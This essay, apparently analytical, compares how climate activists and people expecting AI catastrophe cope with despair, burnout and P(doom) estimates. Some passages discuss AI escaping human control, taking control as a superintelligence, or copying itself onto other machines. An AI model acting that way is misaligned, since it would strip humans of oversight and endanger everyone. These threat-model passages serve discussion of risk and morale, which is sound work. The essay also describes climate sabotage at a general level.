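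Eklöf and colleagues also cite a study that followed activists over time and found that those who thought their movement was close to success were more likely to stay. So activists can continue without expecting to win, but expecting to win probably helps them stay.

Activists who lower their standard for success may keep using a tactic that doesn't work, which is also a risk with Active Hope. One current member told Eklöf and colleagues that the group often discussed strategy for this reason, trying to be self-critical enough to avoid getting stuck and optimistic enough to get going.

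### Keeping despair out of strategy meetings

Many of the groups de Moor studied avoided talking about how bad things might get. Members discussed this in private or in sessions set aside for sharing feelings, and used their strategy meetings to organise the next event. A Manchester activist thought they might be operating under a delusion, but considered it essential.

This arrangement lets people who disagree about the odds work together. It may also be better than banning despair. Giæver and Russell cite research on the AIDS campaign ACT UP, whose anger at the US government first helped it succeed but later contributed to its decline, because members felt there was no room for despair.

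But groups that never discuss the odds can overlook work that becomes more urgent when the odds are bad. De Moor looked for activists who were preparing their cities for heat and floods, and found few outside Antwerp, where the city government had invited residents to help. Most activists thought cutting emissions was more urgent, and some saw adaptation as an excuse for giving up. They were right that cutting emissions still helps after a target is missed, but that doesn't settle how a group should divide its time between cutting emissions and adaptation.

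### Extinction Rebellion and "tell the truth"

XR, which began in Britain in 2018, made despair part of its public message. One of its slogans was "Hope dies, action begins", and its recruitment talk was called "Heading for extinction and what to do about it". XR demanded that governments tell the truth about the climate and the loss of species, cut carbon emissions to net zero by 2025, and set up a citizens' assembly to direct the effort.

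Jem Bendell influenced the movement's outlook. In a chapter of XR's handbook, he wrote, "We should be preparing for societal collapse." Since he also wanted bold emission cuts, XR's members could believe him and still campaign for net zero.

In November 2018, more than 6,000 people blocked five London bridges in an Extinction Rebellion (XR) protest. Police made over 1,100 arrests during the protests of April 2019 and about 1,800 that October. Parliament declared a climate emergency after the April protests, and a citizens' assembly met in 2020, though its decisions were not binding. XR grew rapidly with a very bleak message, but the bleakness may not have caused the growth, since XR also offered a carnival atmosphere, a clear task and the company of people who were just as worried.

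### Did regenerative culture keep members?

Extinction Rebellion (XR)'s founders knew that activists burn out, and made "regenerative culture" one of its principles. The idea owes much to Joanna Macy's workshops. Meetings begin with a check-in, where each person says how they are. Groups also hold grief circles, support members after arrest and encourage them to take breaks. XR describes a yearly cycle in which teams form in spring, protest in summer, celebrate in autumn, and spend the winter reviewing what happened and talking through conflict and grief.

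Regenerative culture is also meant to change how activists think about success. Extinction Rebellion NYC's *Regenerative Culture* warns that urgency brings "an unhealthy obsession with winning".

All 25 activists in Stuart's study spoke well of regenerative culture, and one called XR "my eco-therapy". But Stuart found them through XR's Facebook pages, where people who had left in frustration were unlikely to be active. In Sweden, current members told Eklöf and colleagues that check-ins made it easier to admit to being overloaded and to turn down tasks. One said it was comforting that the others did not blame them.

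Some members left Extinction Rebellion (XR) exhausted, and others left over conflicts that its guidelines and facilitators had failed to resolve. One group brought in outside mediators too late. A former member who had felt harassed said that XR was designed to attract many people within six months, not to last for years. Members found XR's lack of formal leaders inspiring, but informal leaders emerged and some people resented them.

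Regenerative culture sometimes caused arguments. Some of the activists Giæver and Russell interviewed thought it took time away from protest or gave people an excuse for self-indulgence. One said XR ignored the richer ways Black American communities think about resilience. Giæver and Russell also describe a mood of "depressed servitude" among members who assumed everyone would soon be dead. Check-ins evidently had not dispelled this mood.

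These interviews suggest that regenerative culture helped some people stay, but they can't show whether XR lost fewer members because of it. Researchers could find out by comparing local groups that hold regular check-ins with similar groups that don't, and counting how many members remain after a year.

### Climate cafés and the Good Grief Network

People can also share their distress with others without joining a protest group. At a climate café, a small group meets over tea and cake to talk about how climate change makes them feel. Facilitators usually ask people not to give advice or plan campaigns. The format borrows from death cafés, where strangers talk about dying.

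The Good Grief Network, which LaUra Schmidt and Aimee Lewis Reau founded in the United States in 2016, is more structured. Its groups work through ten steps modelled partly on those of Alcoholics Anonymous. Members begin by accepting how serious the situation is and end by putting their energy into meaningful work.

There seems to be no controlled trial of either, and most of the evidence comes from people who took part in the sessions or ran them. Participants may well feel less alone, as the academics in the Swansea workshops did, but that doesn't necessarily mean they become more active. It is perhaps unfair to judge climate cafés on this, since they don't set out to recruit activists.

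### What burns activists out

Activist burnout is when stress from activism builds up until a person has to cut back or stop. *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria* (Lord, Reilly and Löffler-Stastka, 2025) cites an estimate that it affects 50 to 60% of activists. In an interview study by Paul Gorski, 77% of the activists blamed illnesses on burnout, according to *Mason professors delve into causes, symptoms of burnout among activists* (George Mason University, 2016). Two blamed it for their cancer, but the interviews can't show whether they were right.

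Lord and colleagues interviewed five people who had burned out. All felt they had no alternative to activism, and they kept asking why so few others shared the work. Duty can therefore keep people going and also wear them out, because someone who feels obliged to prevent a catastrophe has never done enough. One Swedish activist who left exhausted said nobody tells you to stop.

Burnout also spreads. If five people leave a group of twenty and the rest take over their tasks, each has a third more to do, which makes others more likely to leave.

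Despair about the climate does contribute to burnout. Lilly, one of the five Austrians, said that her burnout and climate anxiety were connected, and described feeling powerless as others drove "blindly towards the abyss". But activists complain at least as often about trouble inside their groups. Gorski interviewed 17 American animal rights activists and identified infighting and marginalisation as one of the three main types of cause. George Mason University reports that some activists of colour said racism within their movements had hastened their burnout. In California, nine of the people who left mentioned disagreement over strategy, eight a lack of community, six doomism and five conflict between individuals.

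Ranking these causes precisely would be a mistake, because Eklöf and colleagues found that doubts about whether protest worked often came together with conflict or exhaustion. Losing a bitter argument about tactics may make it easier for a person to conclude that the cause is hopeless, which may in turn leave them with less patience for the argument.

Hopeful people burn out too. *Voices of a generation* cites a New Zealand study in which young activists started out full of hope, then burned out and withdrew.

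Activists recommend rest, clear limits on their time and sharing the work, but there is little proof that these prevent burnout. In California, seven people who had left activism mentioned self-care and six mentioned taking breaks, while only two current activists mentioned each. People who were already exhausted had more need of rest, so these figures don't show that it drives people away. The Conversation's *How self-compassion can help activists deal with stress* reports that activists who were kinder to themselves felt less hopeless and less burnt out, but people who aren't exhausted may also find it easier to be kind to themselves.

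Self-care also can't fix a shortage of people. In California, training was much more common among activists who stayed. It is a plausible remedy because it gives newcomers something useful to do and lets experienced members hand over tasks. Groups could also settle disputes before people take sides.

### Why mobilisation fell after 2019

In September 2019 organisers counted more than seven million people at climate strikes around the world. The crowds disappeared in early 2020, and nothing on that scale has happened since. Despair is one possible explanation, as Copenhagen shows that a movement can shrink after a defeat it has called final. But the climate movement had suffered no comparable defeat before the crowds disappeared.

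The pandemic fits the timing much better. It stopped mass gatherings within weeks and took away the company that had made activism rewarding. Some former XR members in Sweden said it prompted them to leave, and activists who quit in California described endless video meetings that left them with no boundaries. But the pandemic doesn't explain why the crowds didn't return once restrictions ended.

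XR also had problems before the pandemic. In October 2019 members climbed onto London trains during the morning rush hour, and angry commuters dragged them off. Many in XR had opposed the action. Some of the Swedish leavers had stopped believing in mass mobilisation because protests were no longer growing.

In 2022 and 2023 Britain passed laws restricting protest, and in July 2024 a court sentenced XR's co-founder Roger Hallam to five years in prison, later reduced to four, for planning to block a motorway. This repression came too late to have caused the fall in 2020, but it probably made it harder to recruit people for illegal protests. XR's British branch had already announced in January 2023 that it would stop relying on public disruption, and that April it held a four-day legal protest in London. It had hoped for 100,000 people, and organisers said about 60,000 came, ten times the number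 on the bridges in 2018. Many people were therefore still willing to turn out when they did not risk arrest.

Political defeat has mattered more recently, especially in the United States, where the Trump administration withdrew from international climate agreements. Partial victories can also shrink a movement. Just Stop Oil, a smaller British group known for blocking roads, announced in March 2025 that it would end its protests because the government had adopted its demand for no new oil and gas licences. Prison sentences may also have influenced the decision.

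The pandemic therefore probably explains the sudden drop, while strategy disputes, repression and politics help explain the weak recovery. Despair may also have contributed, but nobody has measured how much. In October 2026, Castiglione and colleagues wrote that climate groups still struggled with small memberships and high turnover.

Membership figures overstate the loss, though. Three of the 13 people who had left XR in Sweden still worked on climate change through party politics or journalism, and some of the Californians who left had moved into trade unions, teaching or neighbourhood projects.

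### Does despair lead to sabotage?

Critics of doom talk sometimes fear that people who think it is too late will turn to sabotage or violence rather than give up. There is some evidence for this in surveys of German students, Indian Muslims and British Muslims that the psychologist Nicole Tausch and colleagues published in 2011. People who doubted that their group could achieve its aims were less inclined to join lawful protest and more inclined to take, or at least support, extreme action. People who felt contempt for their opponents were also more inclined towards extreme action. One XR activist similarly told Stuart that people who know how bad things are realise they have "nothing to lose".

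But none of Tausch's surveys was about climate change, and losing faith in lawful protest is different from believing that catastrophe is certain. Two American activists who damaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline in 2016 and 2017 said they had first tried hearings, petitions, marches and hunger strikes. They had given up on those methods, but still thought they could stop the pipeline. Someone who believes that nothing can reduce the harm has no practical reason to risk prison for sabotage.

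Andreas Malm, the best-known advocate of sabotage, rejects despair. In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), he argues that damaging fossil fuel equipment could deter investment, and he attacks writers such as Jonathan Franzen for fatalism.

Most activists known to have accepted catastrophe have done something milder. XR members who said they had no hope sat in roads and waited for the police. *How Western Buddhist climate activists negotiate climate emotions* reports that many interviewees considered collapse inevitable. Some began to focus on adapting to it, and some coped by doing whatever they personally could. In California, those who had left tended to distrust electoral politics but talked about tree cover, public transport and supporting their neighbours.

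These studies would probably miss saboteurs, who have good reason to avoid interviews. The studies show that despair usually doesn't lead to violence, but they can't rule out that it does in a few people. A better test would take activists who turned to sabotage and others from the same groups who didn't, and compare what they had believed beforehand about the climate and lawful protest.

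## How people with high estimates of AI catastrophe keep working

People who think AI will probably cause a catastrophe have also had to work out how to keep going when they expect to lose. Many of them research AI safety or campaign for limits on AI, and they often give their estimate of the probability of catastrophe as a number, called P(doom).

### P(doom) reaches the public

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, a leading AI company, and quitting the industry. He wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that they soon dominated headlines and cable news.

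Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

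Some estimates are far higher than Hubinger's. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a 2025 essay, gives a guess of 3% or 5% for the chance that things go well. Other people are unsure. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that until recently his "anxiety of choice" was climate change. He agreed to advise a new AI safety institute partly because he did not know how worried he should be.

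Critics think P(doom) estimates are close to meaningless. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that people who can't keep track of all the considerations "just make up a number". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. These objections are largely fair, since there are no past AI catastrophes to count. But a P(doom) is still a statement of what somebody believes, which helps to explain what they do.

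Different people's P(doom) estimates are hard to compare. Hubinger's covers extinction within ten years, while someone else's may cover any catastrophe at any date. Shendruk restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which makes the same figure much more alarming. People also can't tell from an estimate whether more work would lower the risk, which is what they most need to know when deciding whether to keep working.

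### Dying with dignity or playing to your outs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned about AI for more than two decades. In April 2022 he published "Death with Dignity", an essay that treats human survival as practically unattainable. He admitted that it is hard to stay motivated when "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". He therefore proposed aiming instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

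Yudkowsky measures dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, meaning the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying. Each doubling of the odds earns one point. Raising the chance of survival from 50% to 67% therefore earns about as much as raising it from 0.1% to 0.2%, although the second improvement saves far fewer lives on average. Under this measure, people who can't expect to save the world can keep their estimate of the danger and work toward something they can still expect to achieve, which is improving the odds.

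Someone who works a little longer gains a little more dignity in this sense, so pursuing it doesn't mean giving up. But Yudkowsky didn't ask people to exhaust themselves. He had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was closer to 50% and that effort would make more difference. By 2022 he was taking some time off.

Yudkowsky also warned against basing plans on unlikely assumptions. Suppose a researcher has a plan that works only if three unlikely things are true, each with a 20% chance. She may tell herself that she might as well assume each one, because otherwise everyone dies anyway. After three of these assumptions, she is planning for a world that has less than a 1% chance of being real. Yudkowsky thought people should keep working in the world they believe they live in, so that they could take advantage of any good luck.

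Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, found this framing depressing. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and says his strategy is identical to Yudkowsky's, but he wants a different name and mood for it. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a player who is losing badly looks for "outs", the few draws that could still win the game, and keeps trying to win by playing to be ready for them until the game is over.

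Ladish objects that "dying with dignity" usually describes terminally ill patients who accept death, an image he doesn't find inspiring. He prefers to think about how good the future could be, and writes that "hope and long odds aren't mutually exclusive". He concedes that his own phrase could encourage the wishful planning that Yudkowsky warned against. He answers that people without a real out should look for one instead of settling for the nearest bad plan.

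Ladish and Yudkowsky disagree about which words keep people working, and neither offers evidence beyond his own reactions. Ladish acknowledges that some people may do better with Yudkowsky's version. In the climate experiments, a more hopeful text did not make people detectably more willing to act, but most participants were not activists, let alone people who had spent years on the problem.

### Living with the estimate

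*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* focuses more on feelings. Its writer, who goes by Ruby on the forum LessWrong, compares the situation to having a terminally ill relative, except that everyone is ill, including Ruby's young daughter. Ruby thinks people may change a painful emotion by changing the world or correcting a false belief, but not by deceiving themselves with a more pleasant belief or filling their days with distractions.

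That leaves many painful feelings in place, and Ruby advises people to stop fighting them. This advice draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, in which people make room for unpleasant emotions while still doing what matters to them. Ruby stresses that accepting a feeling doesn't mean accepting the situation that caused it. Someone can feel dread at dinner, enjoy the food anyway and go back to work the next morning.

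Ruby describes that work as "creating space for miracles". It probably won't help, but if one of Ruby's assumptions is wrong, people who kept going will be better placed to benefit. Ruby still refuses to find hope in the thought that there is a chance, which is consistent with continuing to work if a small chance is a reason to act but not to feel reassured.

The guide also explains how feelings can distort the estimate. Depression makes every forecast gloomier. People may find it easier to conclude that doom is certain than to live with uncertainty. Someone who has given up hope also suffers less from bad news. A very high P(doom) can therefore be comforting, so people who hold one have reason to check whether they reached it partly for relief.

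In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, an essay from late 2025, Yudkowsky describes how he copes. He thinks going mad as the world ends is a cliché, and he refuses to behave like a badly written character. He also reminds himself that the end of the world isn't about him. Finally, he just decides to stay sane.

Yudkowsky compares the last method to getting out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few seconds, and the picture leads him to do it. It feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he doesn't have to believe anything false about how likely he is to get up. In the same way, he avoids picturing himself falling apart at bad news, because people who expect to fall apart may do so for that reason. This lets him change his behaviour without changing his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

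He doubts that many readers can copy him, and says medication may work better for people whose trouble lies in their brain chemistry. One reader raised the harder problem that people whose sense of purpose depends on leaving something behind may not know what a sane life looks like if nothing will last, and that avoiding drama doesn't help them work that out.

Another LessWrong writer puts the odds of survival at about even and thinks AI may transform the world within one to four years. The writer recommends living with whimsy and advises readers to do useful work but also to take trips, sing karaoke and stop postponing things they enjoy. A commenter worried that such advice treats doom as nearly certain and so discourages people from trying. The writer had called estimates of doom above 90% overconfident, but the commenter had a point about tone, since readers may forget the writer's estimate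 and remember only the advice to make the most of their last years.

Some advice doesn't depend on how likely a person thinks catastrophe is. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022; updated 2023) collects dozens of essays on coping. In one, Duncan Sabien defines victory as having done the best he could with what he had. This resembles the sense of duty that kept some climate activists going, though in California it was equally common among those who later left. In another, Anna Salamon argues that working to exhaustion makes sense in a short emergency, but that AI is not that kind of emergency for most people.

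### What Greenberg's survey found

These essays come from people who found a way to keep working and who enjoy writing about it, so they can't show how most people cope. Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, surveyed people who work on AI, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. He discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez in June 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on such problems.

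Most respondents found the work psychologically difficult, and the typical person reported six problems from a list. The most common was trouble switching off after work (68%), followed by fear of not being good enough for the job (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Just over half (52%) said these problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

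Among these people, trouble with resting, guilt and self-doubt was more common than hopelessness. Greenberg combined hopelessness with depression in a single item, which 29% chose, so the share who felt hopeless may be lower. Only 22% chose fear of death.

Between 60 and 110 people answered each survey question, and most were aged 25 to 45 with less than ten years in the field. Even with a random sample of about 80 people, the true burnout rate could be anywhere from roughly 48% to 70%. But respondents chose to take part, and people who were struggling may have been more interested in the topic, which would make burnout look more common than it is. The survey also probably missed people who had already quit because of stress, which would bias the rate downward.

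The survey's mix of causes makes it harder to apply to AI. An animal welfare campaigner may feel hopeless about factory farming without expecting human extinction. The published results don't separate people by cause or by P(doom), so they can't show whether those with the highest estimates feel worst.

### Is it the doom or the job?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people in these fields discuss their work, suggested that such problems might be ordinary for ambitious young professionals and gathered figures from studies of early-career academics.

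| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving over work-related mental health |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% | 42% of Australian PhD students often had such thoughts |
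| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of doctoral researchers in Berlin were severely lonely, during the pandemic |

The questions differ too much for exact comparison. Clinically significant depression, for example, is a stricter standard than ticking "hopelessness or depression" on a list. Still, the figures are close enough to cast doubt on the idea that thinking about extinction causes most of the distress. The commenter added that people may prefer that explanation because it is more flattering to believe you are exhausted by feeling responsible for the fate of the world than by long hours and competition.

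Another commenter objected that academia is notorious for low pay and scarce permanent jobs, whereas AI safety has plenty of money, so if people in AI safety feel as bad, something else must be affecting them. But many people in AI safety face similar pressures. One projection put the number of places on AI safety research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, many lasting only a few months, while a 2025 estimate put the number of full-time jobs at AI safety organisations at about 1,100. Even if that estimate is too low, many newcomers probably move from one temporary post to the next.

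Both explanations are plausible, and they call for different remedies. If insecure jobs cause most of the harm, longer contracts would help more than advice about facing death. Researchers could learn more by comparing people in similar jobs with very different estimates of P(doom).

### What to say to someone who feels hopeless

Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that anyone who is certain we are doomed is overconfident, and that anyone who isn't certain has something to work on. Unlike Yudkowsky, Ladish and Ruby, Greenberg challenges the estimate itself. The argument rebuts complete certainty, but it gives someone who puts the risk at 95% little beyond a reminder that a 5% chance remains.

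Rodriguez divides the possible futures into those in which AI was never a serious problem, those in which nobody could have solved it, and those in which people's efforts decide the outcome. She feels sad about the hopeless futures, but she can help only in the last group, so she acts as if she were in it.

This comes close to the habit that Yudkowsky warned against, but it can be done soundly. Someone choosing between two research projects can reasonably ignore the futures in which both are useless, because those futures don't favour either project. The mistake is to start believing that one of the projects will probably be useful. Someone who believes that may empty their savings or neglect their children for a plan with a tiny chance of success, which does the same harm whether or not the plan works.

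Starting to work on the problem may also help more than any argument. Some of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell once they began doing something about it, and a couple complained that the survey had no option for saying the work had improved their mental health. Greenberg compares this to behavioural activation, an effective treatment for depression in which patients resume activities they used to value, even if they expect to get nothing from them. But the respondents had all found work on the problem, and the climate evidence is mixed on whether action relieves distress.

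### AI anxiety reaches therapists

By autumn 2026, therapists were also hearing about AI from people outside the field. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) cites a New York Times interview in which Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist, said that fears about AI had become a regular part of her workday and that even clients who didn't work in technology brought them up. Thriveworks' *Survey* (2026) found that one in four Americans felt anxious about AI, though Thriveworks sells therapy and benefits from such findings. "AI anxiety" can also mean worry about losing a job, so these reports don't show how many people fear extinction.

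The therapists that Thriveworks consulted recommend keeping a journal and challenging negative thoughts. In cognitive behavioural therapy, challenging a thought often means listing the evidence for and against it. Greenberg thinks this is unhelpful for people who work on existential risk, because most have already considered the evidence at length and concluded that the danger is real. A therapist who asks them to do it again may seem not to have understood. But the exercise could suit someone frightened by a headline.

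Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They described clients who were excited at first to have found something so important, then came to feel a constant low-level sense of emergency. These clients checked the news compulsively and felt unable to stop working. After some years, many alternated between frantic effort and collapse.

Greenberg explains the compulsive checking with a story about a friend who is afraid of flying. The friend flies often, but he studies the weather forecasts first and cancels if conditions look doubtful. As a result, he learns only that flying is safe when he has checked. Rodriguez points out that flying is safe and AI may not be, but reading every story about a new model doesn't make anyone safer. Greenberg suggests choosing a few reliable sources and ignoring the rest, which is harder for people whose jobs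 depend on keeping up with AI.

### Advice from campaigners

One long-standing volunteer at PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, thinks it more likely than not that everyone will die soon. The volunteer tells every newcomer that ordinary treatments for anxiety and grief still work, because nobody's mind can really take in the end of the world, and that taking action usually reduces anxiety. The volunteer also advises anyone in a crisis to put recovery first, since others will continue the work in the meantime.

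The volunteer had grown more anxious for about a year while donating money and helping online, then broke down one evening and resolved to do whatever seemed most useful. The volunteer started a local group in Phoenix, Arizona, and handed out leaflets, which was terrifying until most people turned out to be friendly. After one meeting, a state legislator drafted a bill on AI transparency.

The story only partly supports the claim that action reduces anxiety. The volunteer becomes depressed when doing nothing and still feels anxious when campaigning, though about presentations and talking to strangers instead of the end of the world. That may well be an improvement. But the volunteer had unusual success, and somebody who handed out leaflets for a year with no result might feel very different.

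*Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents PauseAI's American branch as a place where people can support one another through a "long war". It argues against living in "a constant state of acute panic" and says people have no duty to feel bad about the danger. Extinction Rebellion's regenerative culture had much the same aim, but support between members didn't prevent conflicts or exhaustion. PauseAI may run into the same trouble.

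Others on the forums have suggested borrowing from earlier movements. One commenter proposed adapting Joanna Macy's despair work, as others have done for climate change and rainforest protection. Another, who subscribes to a newsletter about progress on climate change, wanted an equivalent for AI safety. Someone from another safety-critical industry recalled regular meetings where people from different organisations worked through shared technical problems. The meetings made the problems feel less lonely, although emotional support wasn't their purpose.

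New services may not be enough, because people don't always use the ones they have. A coach who had worked with people in effective altruism for nearly five years reported only about a dozen inquiries from that community outside its conferences. A group that offers free therapy-based courses said it struggled to reach people who don't read the forums. Meetings that are already part of the job, like those in the safety-critical industry, would avoid this problem because people would attend them for work.

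## Which climate lessons hold for people who expect an AI catastrophe

Several writers have looked to the climate movement for advice about AI. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, recommends patience and positive messages. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a campaigner, lists mistakes that AI safety advocates could avoid. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren sees an "uncanny resemblance" between the two debates, including their doomers.

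Each lesson works for climate change because of some particular feature of the problem, and it may fail if AI lacks that feature, even if the two problems are otherwise similar.

| Climate lesson | What it depends on | Does AI meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Every fraction of a degree matters | Harm comes in degrees | Yes for most harms, no for extinction |
| Pair the threat with something people can do | Useful actions are within reach | It depends on who the person is |
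| Don't build motivation on deadlines | Work after the date still helps | Only while people still control AI |
| Preparing for harm is not surrender | People can live through the harm | Yes for many harms, no for extinction |

### Small gains against an all-or-nothing outcome

Each tonne of carbon dioxide that a campaign prevents reduces global warming very slightly. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that stopping one coal-fired power plant achieves a result roughly in proportion to the effort, but shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity. He thinks everyone would still die, only slightly later.

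That contrast is about outcomes, but the probability of survival can still rise by small amounts. The value of an effort depends on how many percentage points it adds, which may vary with the starting probability.

Yudkowsky measures "dignity" in log-odds of survival. With natural logarithms, a 50% chance of survival has log-odds of 0, a 5% chance about −2.9 and a 95% chance about 2.9. A research programme that added 0.5 to the log-odds would multiply the odds of survival by about 1.65.

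| Chance of survival before | Chance after adding 0.5 to the log-odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 8% | 3 points |
| 50% | about 62% | 12 points |
| 95% | about 97% | 2 points |

On these figures, the programme does about four times as much good when the chance of catastrophe is 50% as when it is 5%, and slightly more at 5% than at 95%. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone therefore has about as much reason to work on the problem as someone who thinks it almost certainly won't.

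This comparison assumes that equal effort produces equal shifts in log-odds, which nobody has shown. Ladish expects any workable plan to need several things to go right. Suppose survival requires three independent successes, each with a 37% chance, so that the chance of all three is about 5%. Work that adds 0.5 to the log-odds of one success raises its chance to 49%, but raises the chance of survival to only 6.7%. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds of survival itself would raise it to 8%. Some efforts may also achieve very little until they are nearly complete. For example, Yudkowsky thinks a ban on superintelligence has to apply everywhere, because data centres in a single exempt country could produce the system that kills everyone.

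Pessimists who admit they could be wrong have an additional reason to work. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that the chance of survival is 5%, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it is 50%. If her work would add 0.5 to the log-odds of survival in either case, the expected gain is almost 5 percentage points, and about half of it comes from the possibility that she is too pessimistic. She can count that half without wishful thinking as long as she doesn't inflate the 20%.

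Many AI harms come in degrees. *To Address AI Risks* predicts that spam, job losses and automated crime will increase gradually as AI improves, with no threshold at which they suddenly become disastrous. It makes one exception, for the point at which AI could escape human control, and adds that nobody knows where that point is. *Notes from the other existential risk* warns AI safety advocates against inventing a threshold for disaster, as climate campaigners did with 1.5°C. That is good advice about fraud or unemployment, but loss of control may have a real threshold.

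"Every bit helps" is weaker encouragement for someone trying to prevent extinction than for a climate campaigner. A campaigner who closes a power plant can be fairly sure of having prevented some harm, but an AI safety researcher may improve the odds of survival for years and never learn whether it made a difference.

### What a citizen, an activist and a researcher can do

Warnings seem to work better when they come with a useful action, and ordinary citizens can take fewer such actions on AI than on climate change. Someone worried about the climate can cut emissions a little by insulating a house, but nothing similar they could do at home would make AI safer. Blocking a local data centre may keep electricity cheaper nearby, but, as Yudkowsky points out, companies can build elsewhere. A citizen's useful options are mostly political, such as writing to a legislator or voting.

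Warnings about extinction seem to reach the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Those who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe, and no less concerned about more immediate harms. But concern may not lead to action, and the post argues that campaigners who want people to write letters and vote should start with the harms those people already worry about. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people worried about job losses and 27% about AI going rogue, the lowest figure for any concern.

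Activists can do more because they belong to a group that can make demands. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a new coalition in Pittsburgh that includes two unions of about 1,000 members each, the student Democrats and an effective altruism group. The coalition wants a treaty between the United States and China. According to the post, it won't change much by itself and might at best make Pennsylvania's senators somewhat more safety-minded. Members therefore need to believe that people in other cities will organize too, much as climate activists need collective efficacy.

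Researchers have plenty to do, but may doubt that any of it is useful. Ladish spoke to a leading alignment researcher who was less motivated after repeatedly hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. Dahlgren quotes a more encouraging view from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who once thought the problem needed a brilliant insight but now sees about 40 measures, none especially hard, that would probably remove much of the danger. If he is right, researchers know of measures that would help but still need companies to carry them out.

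The climate evidence is most relevant to ordinary citizens. Most of the experiments sampled students or the general public rather than activists. Dablander's survey covered scientists, but it asked about actions outside their jobs, such as signing petitions and flying less. Professionals have a salary, colleagues and years of training, so a gloomy article is unlikely to make them resign immediately. It could gradually change which problems they choose to work on, but the climate experiments didn't measure such changes.

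### Deadlines without a date

The climate movement's "twelve-year" deadline was misleading because cutting emissions after 2030 will still help. AI may have a real deadline, since nobody could do useful safety work after a superintelligent system had taken control. But nobody knows whether or when that will happen.

People who rely on a particular year for motivation therefore risk seeming to have raised a false alarm if that year passes without a catastrophe. They may also neglect work that takes longer to produce results.

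The argument over slow political organising depends largely on how much time remains. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a veteran of campaigns on emissions and economic inequality, warns that such struggles are slow at best and that "we likely do not have time for slow going". *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* replies that some resources should go into a movement in case there is time for one. It notes that even AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years, comes from forecasters who give substantial probability to later dates.

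A rough calculation can help people choose between slow projects and fast ones. Suppose a training scheme for organisers takes six years to produce results, and its founder thinks there is a 40% chance that the decisive events will come later than that. To match a project that produces results immediately, the scheme would have to do two and a half times as much good if it has time to work. The founder can revise the 40% as news comes in and doesn't need to live as if everything ends in a certain year.

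Advice to be patient also depends on a forecast. *To Address AI Risks* said in 2023 that the most serious dangers lay in "the middle and long run" and that there was still time to prepare. People who took that advice now have three fewer years to prepare, so they should check whether the forecast still holds.

### Preparing for harm

*Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that the AI safety field may be repeating the climate movement's old reluctance to discuss adaptation. It quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, who want society to get better at coping with the effects of advanced AI. They argue that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also blocks beneficial uses.

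A hospital, for example, could keep paper procedures ready in case an AI-assisted attack disables its computers, and a government could plan support for workers whose jobs disappear. People can prepare in these ways without giving up on safer AI, just as they can build flood defences without giving up on emission cuts.

The lesson about adaptation doesn't apply to extinction, because only survivors can adapt. Yudkowsky writes that nobody could stay safe from a superintelligence "by hiding in the woods". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90% expects most preparations to help in only one future out of ten, whereas flood defences help in nearly every climate forecast. That person can reasonably spend less on adaptation without being defeatist.

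However, some preparations may also make extinction less likely. Better computer security would stop human criminals and might hinder an AI system that tried to copy itself onto other machines. *Notes from the other existential risk* recommends looking for measures that are worthwhile whichever scenario turns out to be right, and this is a good example. But companies may point to society's defences as a reason to take more risks.

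### When morale changes the forecast

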